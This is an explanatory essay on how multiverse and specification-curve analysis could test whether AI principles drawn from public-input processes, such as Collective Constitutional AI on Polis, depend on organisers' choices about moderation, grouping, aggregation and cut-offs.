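# Multiverse and specification-curve analysis of public input on AI behavior

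## What would a multiverse analysis of public input on AI examine?

A public-input process collects many people's views on how an AI system should behave and turns them into principles or rules. Its organisers decide which proposed rules people vote on, which proposals to remove, how to group the voters and how to count the votes. Sensible organisers could differ on most of these choices. Multiverse analysis, a method from empirical science, computes the result under all the defensible combinations of choices, or a sample of them, and reports the full spread of results. Applied to public input, it would separate the principles that emerge under every defensible procedure from those that depend on one particular procedure. Researchers have measured parts of this, but nobody seems to have published a multiverse analysis covering every stage of a public-input process about AI.

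### Why developers ask the public

Developers of language models increasingly write down how their models should behave. In Constitutional AI, a training method used for Anthropic's Claude models, the developer writes a list of principles called a constitution. The model first learns from answers revised according to those principles, then from feedback that an AI model gives by applying them. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. The developer's own staff has usually decided what goes into these documents.

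Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Collective Constitutional AI* for involving more people in deciding how language models behave. They note that models tend to express the values of a limited part of society, and that whether an answer is harmful depends on the setting and on who receives it, so the people affected are well placed to judge. They then trained a model on principles drawn from about 1,000 US adults. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked a similar number of people in 19 countries to assess model behavior, reasoning that a model's defaults matter greatly even where users can adjust them. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) argue for national models in *Living constitutions*, using Denmark as their example. They argue that a country that builds a model without writing a constitution for it will at best inherit the norms of the large commercial developers.

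Beltoft and colleagues also concede that whoever designs the participatory procedure makes value-laden choices, about who takes part and how to resolve disagreement, that no public has authorised. Putting the procedure itself to a vote doesn't solve this problem, since somebody must design that vote too. A multiverse analysis doesn't solve it either, but it measures how much of the final list would have changed if the organisers had chosen differently.

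### Four stages, with Polis as the example

Choices arise at four stages: generating statements, removing some of them, grouping participants and aggregating votes. These choices are easiest to see on Polis, an open-source web platform from 2012 that organisers in Taiwan and elsewhere have used for national consultations. Huang and colleagues used a modified version.

*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) explains the platform with a mock consultation on whether cats or dogs make the better pet. Participants see one short statement at a time, such as "Cats require less care", and click agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to a statement, but they can add their own (Gelauff's example is "rabbits are undervalued"), which other participants may then vote on.

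The organisers write seed statements before voting opens, so that the first participants have something to vote on and an example of a suitable statement, and participants submit the rest. The organisers then moderate these submissions by accepting, rejecting or rewording them. Under strict moderation, a new statement stays hidden until an organiser approves it, while under permissive moderation it appears at once and an organiser may remove it later. Gelauff found the strict setting in 59 of the 115 Polis conversations with a known policy. The platform's developers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), recommend in *Polis* that organisers remove only nonsense and plainly off-topic material, and they admit that even this can introduce bias. The statements that participants could vote on make up the option set.

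The votes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Many cells are empty because people leave before they have seen every statement. Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, then compresses the table into a two-dimensional map that places people who voted alike close together. It divides the map into two to five opinion groups. Other methods would draw the boundaries elsewhere, and The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, says in *Opinion Groups* that no single method of detecting groups is the right one.

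Last, an aggregation rule uses the votes to select a set of statements. It might rank them by the overall share of voters who agree or by a score that accounts for the opinion groups. Either way, someone has to choose a cutoff for the list.

Dividing the process into four stages is a convenience. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, uses three functions (eliciting ideas, eliciting attitudes towards them, and making sense of the result) and says researchers have paid almost no attention to which algorithms should perform them. Not every process has all four stages in the same form. OpenAI's participants ranked four candidate answers to each of several prompts instead of voting on a slate of rules. The company's researchers, and separately a reasoning model, then inferred changes to the Model Spec from the rankings and the participants' written reasons.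 This procedure involves no opinion groups, but OpenAI still had to choose the prompts, and it acknowledges that its choice shaped the feedback.

### Group-aware consensus

The score that Polis offers for finding agreement across camps is group-aware consensus. For each opinion group, the software estimates the share who agree with a statement, and then it multiplies the estimates together:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g\in G}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s),\qquad P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)=\frac{A_{g,s}+1}{N_{g,s}+2}$$

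*s* is the statement, *G* is the set of opinion groups, *A* is the number of agree votes on the statement within group *g*, and *N* is the group's total votes on it, including passes. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody in the group has voted and keep a few early votes from pushing it to 0 or 1.

Suppose that 98 members of one group voted on a statement and 89 agreed. The estimate is 90/100, or 0.90. In a second group, 48 people voted and 39 agreed, which gives 40/50, or 0.80. The group-aware consensus is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. One can read this as the estimated chance that two people, one drawn at random from each group, would both agree.

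The size of a group does not enter into the product. If the second group's estimate were 0.10, the score would drop to 0.09, whether that group had fifty members or five thousand. The designers intended this. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, which uses a slightly different name for the same score, says the purpose is to counter the tyranny of the majority, because one small group united in opposition can keep a statement from scoring high. It also warns that the score can vary significantly with the opinion groups used to calculate it. A decision about grouping can therefore change the list of principles even if the organisers leave the aggregation rule alone.

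### The garden of forking paths

*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) is the best-known statement of statisticians' long-standing worry about this sort of dependence. It describes a hypothetical researcher who wants to know whether Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a short mathematics test depending on whether the problems concern health care or the military. If the expected pattern appeared only among men, the researcher could explain that men are more ideological, and if it appeared only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. The researcher could also include or exclude independents. Any of these analyses would fit the theory. The researcher may honestly run only one test but would have run a different one if the data had looked different. The p-value, which measures how surprising the data would be if there were no effect, is then weaker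 evidence than it appears.

Gelman and Loken distinguish this from "fishing", in which someone runs many tests and reports the best result. They came to regret using that word because it suggests a conscious search, so researchers who know they ran only one test conclude that they don't have the problem.

Analytic choices begin before any test, when researchers prepare the data. *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (American Scientist, 2014), the published version of Gelman and Loken's essay, compares two papers on women's menstrual cycles that appeared in the same psychology journal in the same year, one about the color of clothing and the other about politics. Both teams compared women around ovulation with women at other times, but they used different rules for excluding data and compared different days. Each reported statistical significance for the contrast it had chosen to focus on.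 Moderation is a fairly close counterpart in a public-input process, since removing a statement before the count resembles excluding data before the test.

Gelman and Loken are concerned with choices that depend on the data, which a researcher can avoid by fixing the analysis in advance. The analogy is limited because doing so gives less protection here. Huang and colleagues set their moderation criteria before voting began, which guards against steering the outcome, but another team could have set different, equally justified criteria just as early and arrived at a different list.

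A deeper difference is that public input may have no true value to estimate. In the mathematics test, the effect has some true size, possibly zero, and some analyses come closer to it than others. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that a collective will does not exist independently of the procedure used to represent it, though some representations are more reasonable than others. If they are right, the spread of results across procedures is not error around a true value, and averaging the results brings nobody closer to what the public "really" thinks. The analysis would still be useful, because an organisation that runs such a process usually wants to say that the public chose these principles, and that claim is stronger if the principles would also have survived the procedures that other competent organisers would have used. Revel and Pénigaud also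 ask designers to make their choices explicit, so that people can judge whether those choices are legitimate.

A choice point is a step at which organisers or analysts had more than one defensible option, such as strict or permissive moderation. A specification is one complete path through the process, with one option taken at every choice point. A multiverse analysis reports the result under all the defensible specifications, or under a sample if there are too many. The number of specifications grows quickly because the options multiply. Two moderation policies, four possible numbers of groups and two aggregation rules already give 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 specifications. Analysts often display the results as a specification curve, a chart that sorts the results by size and shows underneath which choices produced each one. For public input, the natural result to record under each specification is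 the set of selected statements. A statement's inclusion share is the fraction of specifications in which it is selected.

### An invented case with three statements

Suppose 100 people each vote on three proposed rules for a chatbot, and the organisers will adopt one. The software divides the voters into opinion groups of 80 and 20. For simplicity, these made-up figures leave out the added 1 and 2, which would change each score by less than 0.03 and would not alter the order.

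| Statement | Agree in larger group (80 people) | Agree in smaller group (20 people) | Overall share who agree | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "The chatbot should decline to give medical advice." | 76 (0.95) | 8 (0.40) | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| B. "The chatbot should say when it is unsure." | 64 (0.80) | 15 (0.75) | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| C. "The chatbot should refer users to a human expert." | 48 (0.60) | 18 (0.90) | 0.66 | 0.54 |

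If the organisers rank by overall agreement, A wins. If they rank the same votes by group-aware consensus, B wins and A comes last. Both rules are defensible, because the first treats every voter alike and the second keeps a large group from overriding a small one. Across these two specifications, A and B each have an inclusion share of one half, and C has zero.

A second choice point is whether to divide the 100 people into opinion groups at all. If the organisers had treated them as a single public, the product would have only one factor, group-aware consensus would equal overall agreement, and A would win under either rule. The effect of the aggregation rule therefore depends on the grouping, which is why a multiverse analysis varies the choices in combination, not only one at a time. Two groupings and two rules give four specifications, and A wins three of them. Its inclusion share has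 risen from one half to three quarters only because the analyst added a second grouping. An inclusion share depends on which alternatives the analyst chose to include, and it is not the probability that a principle is the right one.

### Three sources of variation

Two runs of a public-input process can end in different lists because the organisers made different choices or because different people took part. An organiser who recruits 1,000 participants could have recruited another 1,000, whose votes would have differed somewhat. Statisticians estimate this variation with the bootstrap, which draws repeated samples, with replacement, from the data in hand. OpenAI reported bootstrapped 95% confidence intervals for the agreement between its participants and sections of the Model Spec, and recruiting more people would narrow such intervals.

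Software adds some randomness of its own. Polis begins its grouping calculation from a random starting point. Gelauff ran the calculation from six independent starting points on 180 conversations, and the groupings were identical in 97.8% of cases, so chance has little effect on this step. Chance also affects who votes on what, because Polis chooses each participant's next statement by a weighted random draw while voting is open. Gelauff's check does not cover that draw, which nobody can rerun on stored votes.

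A multiverse analysis examines the third source, organisers' defensible choices. Neither a larger sample nor repeated runs of the software will reduce their effect. If 100 million people voted in the invented case in the same proportions, A would still win under one rule and B under the other. A result can therefore have a narrow confidence interval and still depend heavily on procedure. OpenAI's intervals, for example, do not cover its choice of prompts or of the model that interpreted the Model Spec. The company says that results can change with the underlying model and leaves testing this to future research.

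A multiverse analysis would also examine platform defaults. Gelauff attributes the outcome of a Polis conversation jointly to the developer, the organiser and the participants, and the developer capped the number of reported groups at five. An organiser who accepts the cap is still making a choice, perhaps without noticing, because the votes can usually be exported and analysed with other software.

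To isolate the third source, an analyst keeps the votes and the random starting point fixed and changes only the choices. This works well for grouping and aggregation, which operate on votes already cast. It works in only one direction for moderation, because the analyst can delete more statements from the table but cannot recover votes on a statement that the organisers never showed to anyone. It hardly works for seed statements, because a different opening list could have prompted different submissions and votes. To learn what those would have been, somebody would have to run the process again with new participants, ideally assigned at random to one list or the other.

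## How do multiverse and specification-curve analyses work in empirical research?

A multiverse analysis keeps the raw data fixed and varies what researchers do with them. Steegen, Tuerlinckx, Gelman and Vanpaemel (2016) named the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They observe that researchers partly construct the data they analyse by sorting answers into categories, averaging several questions into one score and leaving some participants out. There are often several equally reasonable ways to make these choices. Each combination of choices produces a different dataset from the same answers, and each dataset can produce a different result.

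### Fertility and religiosity in 120 datasets

Their worked example uses two studies by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius (2013), with 275 and 502 participants, on whether women's religious and political attitudes vary with fertility over the menstrual cycle. The topic is close to the ones Gelman and Loken had used to illustrate forking paths. In both studies, the effect of fertility on religiosity seemed to depend on whether a woman had a partner (p = 0.012 and p = 0.004). At fertile points in the cycle, single women reported less religiosity and women in committed relationships reported more.

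Steegen and colleagues identified five choice points between the raw answers and this result. Where possible, they took the alternatives at each point from other papers by Durante and her collaborators, so it is hard to argue that nobody in the field would have chosen them.

| Choice point | Original choice | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Which cycle days count as fertile | Days 7–14 high, days 17–25 low | Four other divisions, such as days 9–17 high and 18–25 low |
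| How to estimate the start of the next period | From the interval between the last two periods | From the cycle length the woman gave as typical; from the date she expected (second study only) |
| Who counts as single | Women with no partner, plus those "dating or involved with only one partner" | Only women with no partner, with the ambiguous category either counted as in a relationship or dropped |
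| Whether to exclude women with irregular cycles | No exclusion | Exclusion by calculated cycle length; exclusion by reported cycle length |
| Whether to exclude women unsure of their dates | No exclusion | Exclusion below a set level of certainty |

The options in the first study multiply to 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Some are inconsistent, such as those that exclude women based on their reported cycle length but predict their next period from the calculated length. Removing the 60 inconsistent combinations leaves 120 datasets. The second study had one more way of estimating the next period, so it had 270 combinations, and 210 after removing the inconsistent ones.

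The first study's published result was unusual. Only 7 of the 120 datasets gave a p-value below 0.05, and the other p-values ranged from 0.05 to 1. If fertility had no effect and each test had a 5% error rate, six datasets would fall below the threshold on average. In the second study, 88 of the 210 datasets (42%) gave a significant result for religiosity. That share was 8% for attitudes to fiscal policy, and between 46% and 57% for social attitudes, voting preferences and campaign donations.

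Steegen and colleagues drew a grid with one cell for each combination of choices and shaded the cells with p-values below 0.05 to see which choices mattered. For religiosity in the second study, the definition of fertile days and the treatment of women who were "dating or involved with only one partner" mostly determined whether the effect was significant. When the analysts counted those women as being in a relationship, the effect was mostly no longer significant. The exclusion rules had little influence.

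Researchers can therefore also use the grid to see how to improve the research. A less ambiguous question about relationships would remove that choice point, cutting the 120 datasets to 40 and the 210 to 70. A better theory of when women are fertile would remove other choice points. Steegen and colleagues call this deflating the multiverse.

They did not set a threshold at which a finding counts as robust, and their method does not produce a single summary figure. If all the options seem equally plausible, an analyst can average the p-values, which gives roughly the p-value of a study that had picked its options at random in advance. They also point out that the method does not require p-values. An analyst can record an effect size or any other result under each combination of options, so in theory the result could be a list of principles for a chatbot.

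### The specification curve and its joint test

A count such as 7 of 120 is hard to judge because the tests reuse many of the same women, so their results tend to be correlated. In *Specification Curve* (2015), Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson proposed a test that accounts for this correlation. It is the last step of specification-curve analysis, which they published in final form as *Specification curve analysis* (2020). The figures below come from the 2015 working paper.

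Analysts begin by listing the specifications they consider reasonable, meaning those that fit the theory under test, that they expect to be statistically valid, and that don't repeat another specification. For example, adding 1 to a variable before taking its logarithm is practically the same as adding 1.1, so the list should include only one of the two. If there are many thousands of combinations, analysts can use a random sample of them. Simonsohn and colleagues acknowledge that the list will never be complete, because nobody thinks of every alternative when drawing it up.

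They tried the method on a disputed claim by Jung and colleagues (2014) that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people find them less threatening and take fewer precautions. There were again five choice points. Jung and colleagues had left out the two deadliest storms, Katrina and Audrey, but an analyst could also keep both, drop only Katrina, or drop some of the costliest storms as well. An analyst could rate the femininity of a name on an 11-point scale or record only whether it is male or female. The other three choices were the type of regression (the statistical model that relates deaths to the name and other features of the storm), the control variables, and whether a feminine name should matter for every storm or mainly for destructive ones. Together, these choices gave 1,728 valid, non-redundant combinations.

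The analysts then run the specifications and plot the estimates as a curve. Here, each estimate is the number of additional deaths when a storm has a feminine name. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 had the sign that Jung and colleagues predicted, but only 37 were statistically significant. A negative estimate required a rather odd combination of choices, including a linear regression that ignored the year of the storm.

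Four published critiques had each disputed particular modelling decisions in the original paper. Readers of the specification curve do not have to settle those arguments, because even among specifications that kept the original set of storms and treatment of damages, almost any other change made the effect nonsignificant.

It may still look impressive that 98.6% of the estimates point the same way. The joint test shows how little this means. Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names at random among the storms, which breaks any link between a name and the number of deaths but leaves the rest of the data intact. They ran all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data and repeated the exercise 500 times. This gave them 500 curves from a world in which names have no effect, and they compared the real curve with these in three ways:

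| Feature of the curve | Hurricane data | p-value from the joint test |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 1.63 additional deaths | 0.459 |
| Estimates with the predicted sign | 1,704 of 1,728 | 0.156 |
| Significant estimates with the predicted sign | 37 of 1,728 | 0.850 |

The last p-value is 0.85 because 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets produced at least 37 significant estimates. The agreement in sign is unremarkable because estimates from specifications that differ only in a control variable or an outlier rule will mostly err in the same direction on any given dataset.

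A finding from a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) held up better. Employers received fictitious résumés, some with distinctively Black names, and all 90 specifications run by Simonsohn and colleagues showed fewer callbacks for those names. The median difference was 3.1 percentage points, and 85 of the 90 estimates were significant. The joint p-value was below 0.002 both for the median and for the number of significant estimates, but it was 0.125 for the sign alone, even though all 90 estimates had the same sign. The experiment's second claim, that a better résumé helped Black applicants less, had only weak support, with 13 of 90 estimates significant and one of the three joint tests below 0.05.

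Shuffling suits data in which names were assigned at random. For other data, analysts alter the data so that no effect exists, then draw repeated samples from the altered version. The documentation for *boot_null*, a function in the R package specr, describes this procedure, which uses 500 samples by default.

The joint test can also remain valid when the individual tests are flawed. Simonsohn and colleagues simulated data with no true effect and ran five regressions whose assumptions the data violated. Each regression gave a false positive more than 40% of the time, while the joint test did so about 5% of the time, the intended rate. However, a small joint p-value doesn't show which specifications to believe.

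### Vibration ratios and model robustness

Several related methods summarise the same kind of spread in other ways. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) list eight and treat them all as forms of multiverse analysis. A vibration ratio is the largest estimate of an association divided by the smallest, across different analysis choices. If estimates of how much a food multiplies the risk of a disease range from 1.2 to 1.8, the ratio is 1.5. The ratio uses only the two extremes, so a single odd specification can inflate it, and it makes no sense for estimates that change sign, as the hurricane estimates do. Computational model robustness summarises the whole distribution. As Young and Cumberworth (2025) describe in *The Many Worlds of Analysis*, analysts choose plausible ingredients, such as control variables, variable definitions and ways of calculating standard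 errors, and have a computer estimate every combination. They then report the distribution and each ingredient's influence on the estimates. The largest such analysis that Young and Cumberworth know of ran more than nine billion regressions. The joint test of a specification curve summarises how surprising the results would be as a whole if there were no effect, while the grid of Steegen and colleagues shows every result without summarising them.

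### What recent guides add

Researchers have used these methods for ten years and have developed practical advice on them. In *Multicurious*, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) offer a guide for several disciplines, from defining the focus of the analysis to interpreting its results. They ask researchers to decide at the outset which result to track and whether they want to measure how far the results vary, trace the variation to particular choices, or draw a conclusion about the effect itself. These aims call for different designs. Tracing the variation, for example, requires a careful way of recording how similar two specifications are.

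Short and colleagues also want researchers to judge both single options and whole specifications. An aggressive rule for removing outliers and a complex statistical model may each be defensible, but together they can give unstable results in a small sample. They recommend preregistering the list of specifications and the reasons for it. They write mainly about quantitative research but say the same principles apply to qualitative work, where two researchers may use different but equally defensible schemes for coding interviews. Public-input processes that collect written reasons involve the same kind of interpretation.

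Computational social science uses computers to analyze large digital datasets such as news archives and social media posts. Linde and colleagues argue that it needs multiverse analysis even more than other social science does, because its methods involve so many settings. One of their cases is a study by Chan and Rauchfleisch (2023) of whether news outlets write more about China if their country trades more with it. The original study covered 61 outlets and estimated the effect at 0.25 (on a logarithmic scale), with a 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, from 0.15 to 0.34. Linde and colleagues varied six decisions, such as whether an article needs one China-related keyword or ten to count as coverage of China, which gave 144 combinations. All the central estimates were positive, and most but not all of the intervals excluded zero, so these decisions affect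 the statistical significance of the finding more than its direction.

Some algorithms never settle on an answer for certain combinations of data and settings. Researchers then change the settings until the program works, and they rarely mention this in the paper. Linde and colleagues also want researchers to report the failed combinations, because a failure limits which specifications anyone can use and may be a sign that the model does not suit the data.

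For a public-input process, how an analyst treats failed runs can change the headline figure. Suppose an analyst attempts 40 specifications, the grouping algorithm fails in 10 of them, and a statement appears in 24 of the remaining 30 lists. The statement appears in 80% of completed runs and 60% of attempted runs, and a reader needs both figures. A run in which no statement reaches the cutoff counts as a completed run with an empty list.

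Cost is another obstacle, especially where each run requires a large language model. Linde and colleagues suggest a "mini-multiverse" limited to the most important choices and registered in advance, though they admit that deciding which choices are important is itself a choice. They also cite evidence that researchers can reach different conclusions by switching language models or rewording the prompt. A multiverse analysis of OpenAI's process would therefore have to vary the reasoning model and its prompt.

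### From one coefficient to a list of statements

Much of this carries over to public input. Organisers can list their choice points, discard combinations that make no sense, run the rest on the stored votes and record which choices led to which list. The rule against redundant specifications also matters. In the invented case with three statements, the three specifications that statement A won all amount to ranking by overall agreement. If the analyst counts that calculation once, as Simonsohn and colleagues would require, two specifications remain and A's inclusion share falls back from three quarters to one half.

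The result itself is harder to translate. An estimate of additional deaths is a number, so one can sort 1,728 of them and find the median. Lists of statements have no natural order. An analyst can calculate an inclusion share for each statement, or measure how far each list overlaps with the one that the organisers adopted. A common measure of overlap, the Jaccard index, divides the number of statements that two lists share by the number that appear on at least one of them:

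$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If the adopted list has five statements and another specification keeps three of them and replaces two, the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. One could sort the lists by this figure and draw a specification curve, but the curve would not show which two statements were replaced. It may matter a great deal whether they concerned medical advice or the chatbot's tone.

If every specification selects exactly five statements, the inclusion shares always add up to five, so one statement's share can rise only if another's falls. Regression estimates have no such constraint. Similar statements can also split their share. Suppose that "The chatbot should say when it is unsure" makes the list under half the specifications and "The chatbot should admit uncertainty" under the other half. Each has an inclusion share of one half, although every specification selects the same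 idea. A statement that slips from fifth place to sixth also drops off the list even if its score has barely changed, so it is worth recording scores and ranks along with the selection.

The joint test is the part that transfers worst, because it depends on a clear definition of "no effect". In the hurricane data, "no effect" means that the name makes no difference to the number of deaths. A vote on rules for a chatbot has no such cause and outcome. One could shuffle the votes on each statement among the participants who cast them, which would preserve each statement's overall level of agreement but remove the connections between votes on different statements that define the opinion groups. A list ranked by overall agreement would not change, so this could test the groups but not support for the list. One could instead shuffle each participant's votes among the statements that person saw,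 which would make all statements about equally popular. With 1,000 voters, the real data would almost certainly look different from that, and the organisers would learn only that people like some rules better than others.

Organisers need to know whether another competent team would have produced much the same list, and they don't need a null hypothesis to find out. They can measure how much the lists vary and trace the variation to particular choices, two of the aims that Short and colleagues describe. The remaining aim, drawing a conclusion about an underlying effect, has no clear equivalent if the public's will does not exist apart from the procedure that represents it.

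The advice to deflate the multiverse applies only in part. Clearer wording would help with an ambiguous statement, as it would with the ambiguous question about dating. But better measurement cannot settle whether to count all voters alike or to protect a small group from a large one. Somebody has to make that choice on other grounds, and until then both rules belong in the analysis.

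## Where are the choices in a real public-input process?

The Collective Constitutional AI experiment is a good test case because its organisers documented most of their decisions. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran it in 2023, and Anthropic described it as very preliminary. In their 2024 paper on it, Huang and colleagues chart their main decisions at each stage and give reasons for many of them. They also released the anonymised input and the code used to build the constitution, and they suggest that later researchers run sensitivity analyses on such choices.

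### Recruitment and seed statements

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes its target sample as "roughly representative". The team hired a survey company to recruit 1,002 US adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The team couldn't match on race because it depended on the company's demographic tools.

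Candidates answered two screening questions, one about topics they had recently discussed with friends or family and one about news they had recently read. According to the paper's appendix, the team invited those who picked generative AI in both answers. The main text says "or" instead of "and", which would make the filter much looser. Pilots without the filter had produced more spam, even though the team had tried other ways of explaining the topic. The team assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, since a Pew survey had found that 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. That is weak support, because far more people have heard of a product than have talked about it in the past month. Huang and colleagues recommend a fuller educational component for communities with little exposure to AI.

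Voting opened with 21 seed statements. In pilots without seeds, participants were often confused and proposed out-of-scope rules. Seven of the seeds came from Anthropic's existing constitution, and the team tagged eight of the 21 as potentially controversial. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that the seeds made a material difference, because only the first few voters were more likely to see them than other statements. They did not test this, and their published lists give some reason for doubt. The wording of nine seeds reappears in the final constitution, and the team did not merge four of those nine with anything a participant wrote. None of the eight controversial seeds reappears. Participants might have written the same nine rules without the seeds, but moderators removed duplicates, so the result does not show whether anyone submitted one.

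The team also changed Polis so that participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. Huang and colleagues report that this reduced duplicates and nonsense. But participants also read other people's rules before writing their own, which may have influenced what they wrote.

### From 1,127 submissions to 75 principles

Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderation. The team based its criteria on existing guidelines for Polis and removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant, or too badly phrased to understand. Where possible, moderators reworded a statement instead of deleting it, so "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users."

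The team treated a statement as irrelevant if training on a constitution could not bring it about. This ruled out "The AI should report illegal activity" and a rule about keeping up with current events. Another moderator could have applied the same test differently. The final constitution favors responses that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement", although this kind of chatbot does not learn from its conversations. When asked, the model trained on the public's principles answered that it did. The team could also have been more lenient, for example by keeping duplicates, since it merged similar statements after the vote anyway.

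The participants cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. (Huang and colleagues give an average of 34, which matches the number of votes divided by the 1,127 submissions.) Even if every vote fell on one of the 275 surviving statements, the votes would fill only 14% of the table of participants and statements. Polis filled the remaining cells with averages before grouping the participants. An analyst could instead compare two participants only on statements that both had voted on. But with 38 votes each, spread evenly over 275 statements, two people would have only about five statements in common, which is little to base a comparison on.

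The team used Polis's standard grouping method, which produced two opinion groups. It could instead have treated the participants as a single public or asked for more groups. Adding groups tends to lower group-aware consensus, because that score is a product with one factor per group.

The team chose group-aware consensus as the aggregation rule to protect small groups from the majority. Readers can easily miss this choice. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), for example, describes the process as a kind of majority rule in which the principles chosen by most participants would govern. That describes a ranking by overall agreement, a reasonable alternative that the team didn't use.

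The public statements' scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70, and Huang and colleagues had to choose a cut-off. They broke down the 58 principles in Anthropic's existing constitution into 95 distinct ideas, then took the highest-scoring public statements until these also contained 95 ideas. Two people split the statements into ideas independently and settled their differences by consensus. The effective cut-off was a score of 0.723, roughly what a statement gets when 85% of each group agrees. The team wanted a constitution of similar length and density so that their unmodified training method would be likely to work and the two resulting models would be comparable. They acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point and name several alternatives: a different threshold, matching the number of principles instead of ideas, or keeping every statement and giving those with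 higher scores more weight in training.

These technical reasons explain why the list had to be kept to a manageable length, but they don't show that the public supported 95 ideas rather than 60 or 120. The cut-off is also just above the median score, where a small shift could affect many statements.

The team then merged similar statements. Huang and colleagues explain that people had submitted these without seeing all the earlier ones, and that keeping the repetition would have given those ideas undue weight. Three people merged the statements independently and then agreed on one version. Ten statements about objectivity became four, for example. The team could have kept the duplicates, as Anthropic had in its own constitution, where the word "harmless" appears six times.

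Merging statements can produce a rule that nobody voted on, so it has no score of its own. For example, one principle combines three statements to favor responses that promote the common good, encourage peaceful dialogue and help communities flourish. A participant may have agreed with one of those statements without having seen the other two. The team could have put the merged rules to a second vote.

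Finally, the team reworded each statement to fit the format used in training. It had asked the public for rules of the form "The AI should…" because participants found these clearer, but Constitutional AI compares two responses and needs an instruction such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". The team kept the changes as small as it could, but the format still turned prohibitions into comparisons. For example, the team merged "AI should never control humans" with two similar statements into a preference for the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans". The final constitution had 75 principles.

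This step depends on what kind of document the developer wants. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) presents Anthropic's current constitution as a detailed description of the company's intentions for Claude, and *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes it as an extended explanation of why Claude should behave in certain ways. To add public principles to such a document, rather than to a list of one-line instructions, someone would have to write the reasons for each one, which leaves far more room for interpretation than a fixed template.

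### Counting the choices

The table lists the main choice points. Some alternatives come from Huang and colleagues, and the others are suggestions for an analysis.

| Choice point | What the team did | Possible alternatives | Can an analyst test it on stored votes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | US adults familiar with generative AI | No screening; other countries | No |
| Seed statements | 21, seven of them from Anthropic's constitution | A different list; no seeds | No |
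| Votes required before submitting | 30 | None; some other number | No |
| Moderation | 275 statements kept | Stricter or looser criteria | Stricter only |
| Missing votes | Filled with averages | Comparison on shared statements only | Yes |
| Grouping | Two groups | One group; three or more | Yes |
| Aggregation rule | Group-aware consensus | Overall agreement; agreement in the least favorable group | Yes |
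| Cut-off | 95 ideas | 58 principles; a fixed score | Yes |
| Merging | By hand, after selection | No merging; merging by another team | Yes, with new analysts |
| Rewording | "Choose the response that…" | Original wording; explanatory prose | Wording only; effects need retraining |

Suppose an analyst varies six of these choices. The options below are invented for illustration, and nobody appears to have run this grid on the data.

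- Moderation has three options: keep all 275 statements, drop those too vague to guide a model (such as "AI should be good oriented"), or also drop those that describe abilities the model lacks.
- Missing votes have two: fill them with averages or compare participants only on shared statements.
- Grouping has four: two, three, four or five groups.
- The aggregation rule has four: overall agreement, group-aware consensus, agreement in the least favorable group, or the average of the groups' agreement rates with every group counting equally.
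- The cut-off has three: 95 ideas, 58 principles or 30 principles.
- Merging has two: merge duplicates or leave them separate.

The number of combinations is

$$3\times2\times4\times4\times3\times2=576.$$

Some of these combinations are duplicates. A ranking by overall agreement ignores the groups, so it isn't affected by the number of groups or by how the software filled the gaps before forming them. The eight combinations of those two choices therefore count as one specification. This applies to each of the 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations of moderation policy, cut-off and merging policy, so 18 × 7 = 126 combinations are repeats and 450 distinct specifications remain. Overall agreement accounts for a quarter of the grid with the repeats included, and 18 of 450, or 4%, with them removed. Neither share reflects a judgement about how much weight the rule deserves, so an analyst should report results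 separately for each rule as well as in total.

A computer could quickly rank the statements under all 450 specifications, but the manual work would take longer. Huang and colleagues merged statements after selecting them, and other specifications would select statements that the team never had to merge. It would be easier to split all 275 statements into ideas and identify the duplicates once, before running any specification, and then apply the same decisions to every specification.

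The analyst should also reproduce the published result before varying it, which may take some investigation. The two opinion groups shown in the paper have 708 and 386 members, 92 more in total than the 1,002 participants. In the appendix on merging, the row on diversity mistakenly lists the original statements from the row on asking for clarification, so readers can't tell from the paper which statements went into the principle about accepting different kinds of people.

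### Reanalysis and new collection

Rerunning the analysis on the stored votes shows exactly what the organisers would have got from those votes if they had handled missing votes, grouping, aggregation or the cut-off differently.

An analyst can test stricter moderation only approximately. If the team had rejected 50 more statements at the time, participants would have cast those votes on other statements, and some might have written different ones. Deleting 50 columns from the finished table reproduces neither effect. An analyst can delete the seed statements in the same way, but the participants who read them still had them in mind when they wrote their own rules. Looser moderation can't be tested unless the data include votes cast on statements before a moderator removed them, which is worth checking.

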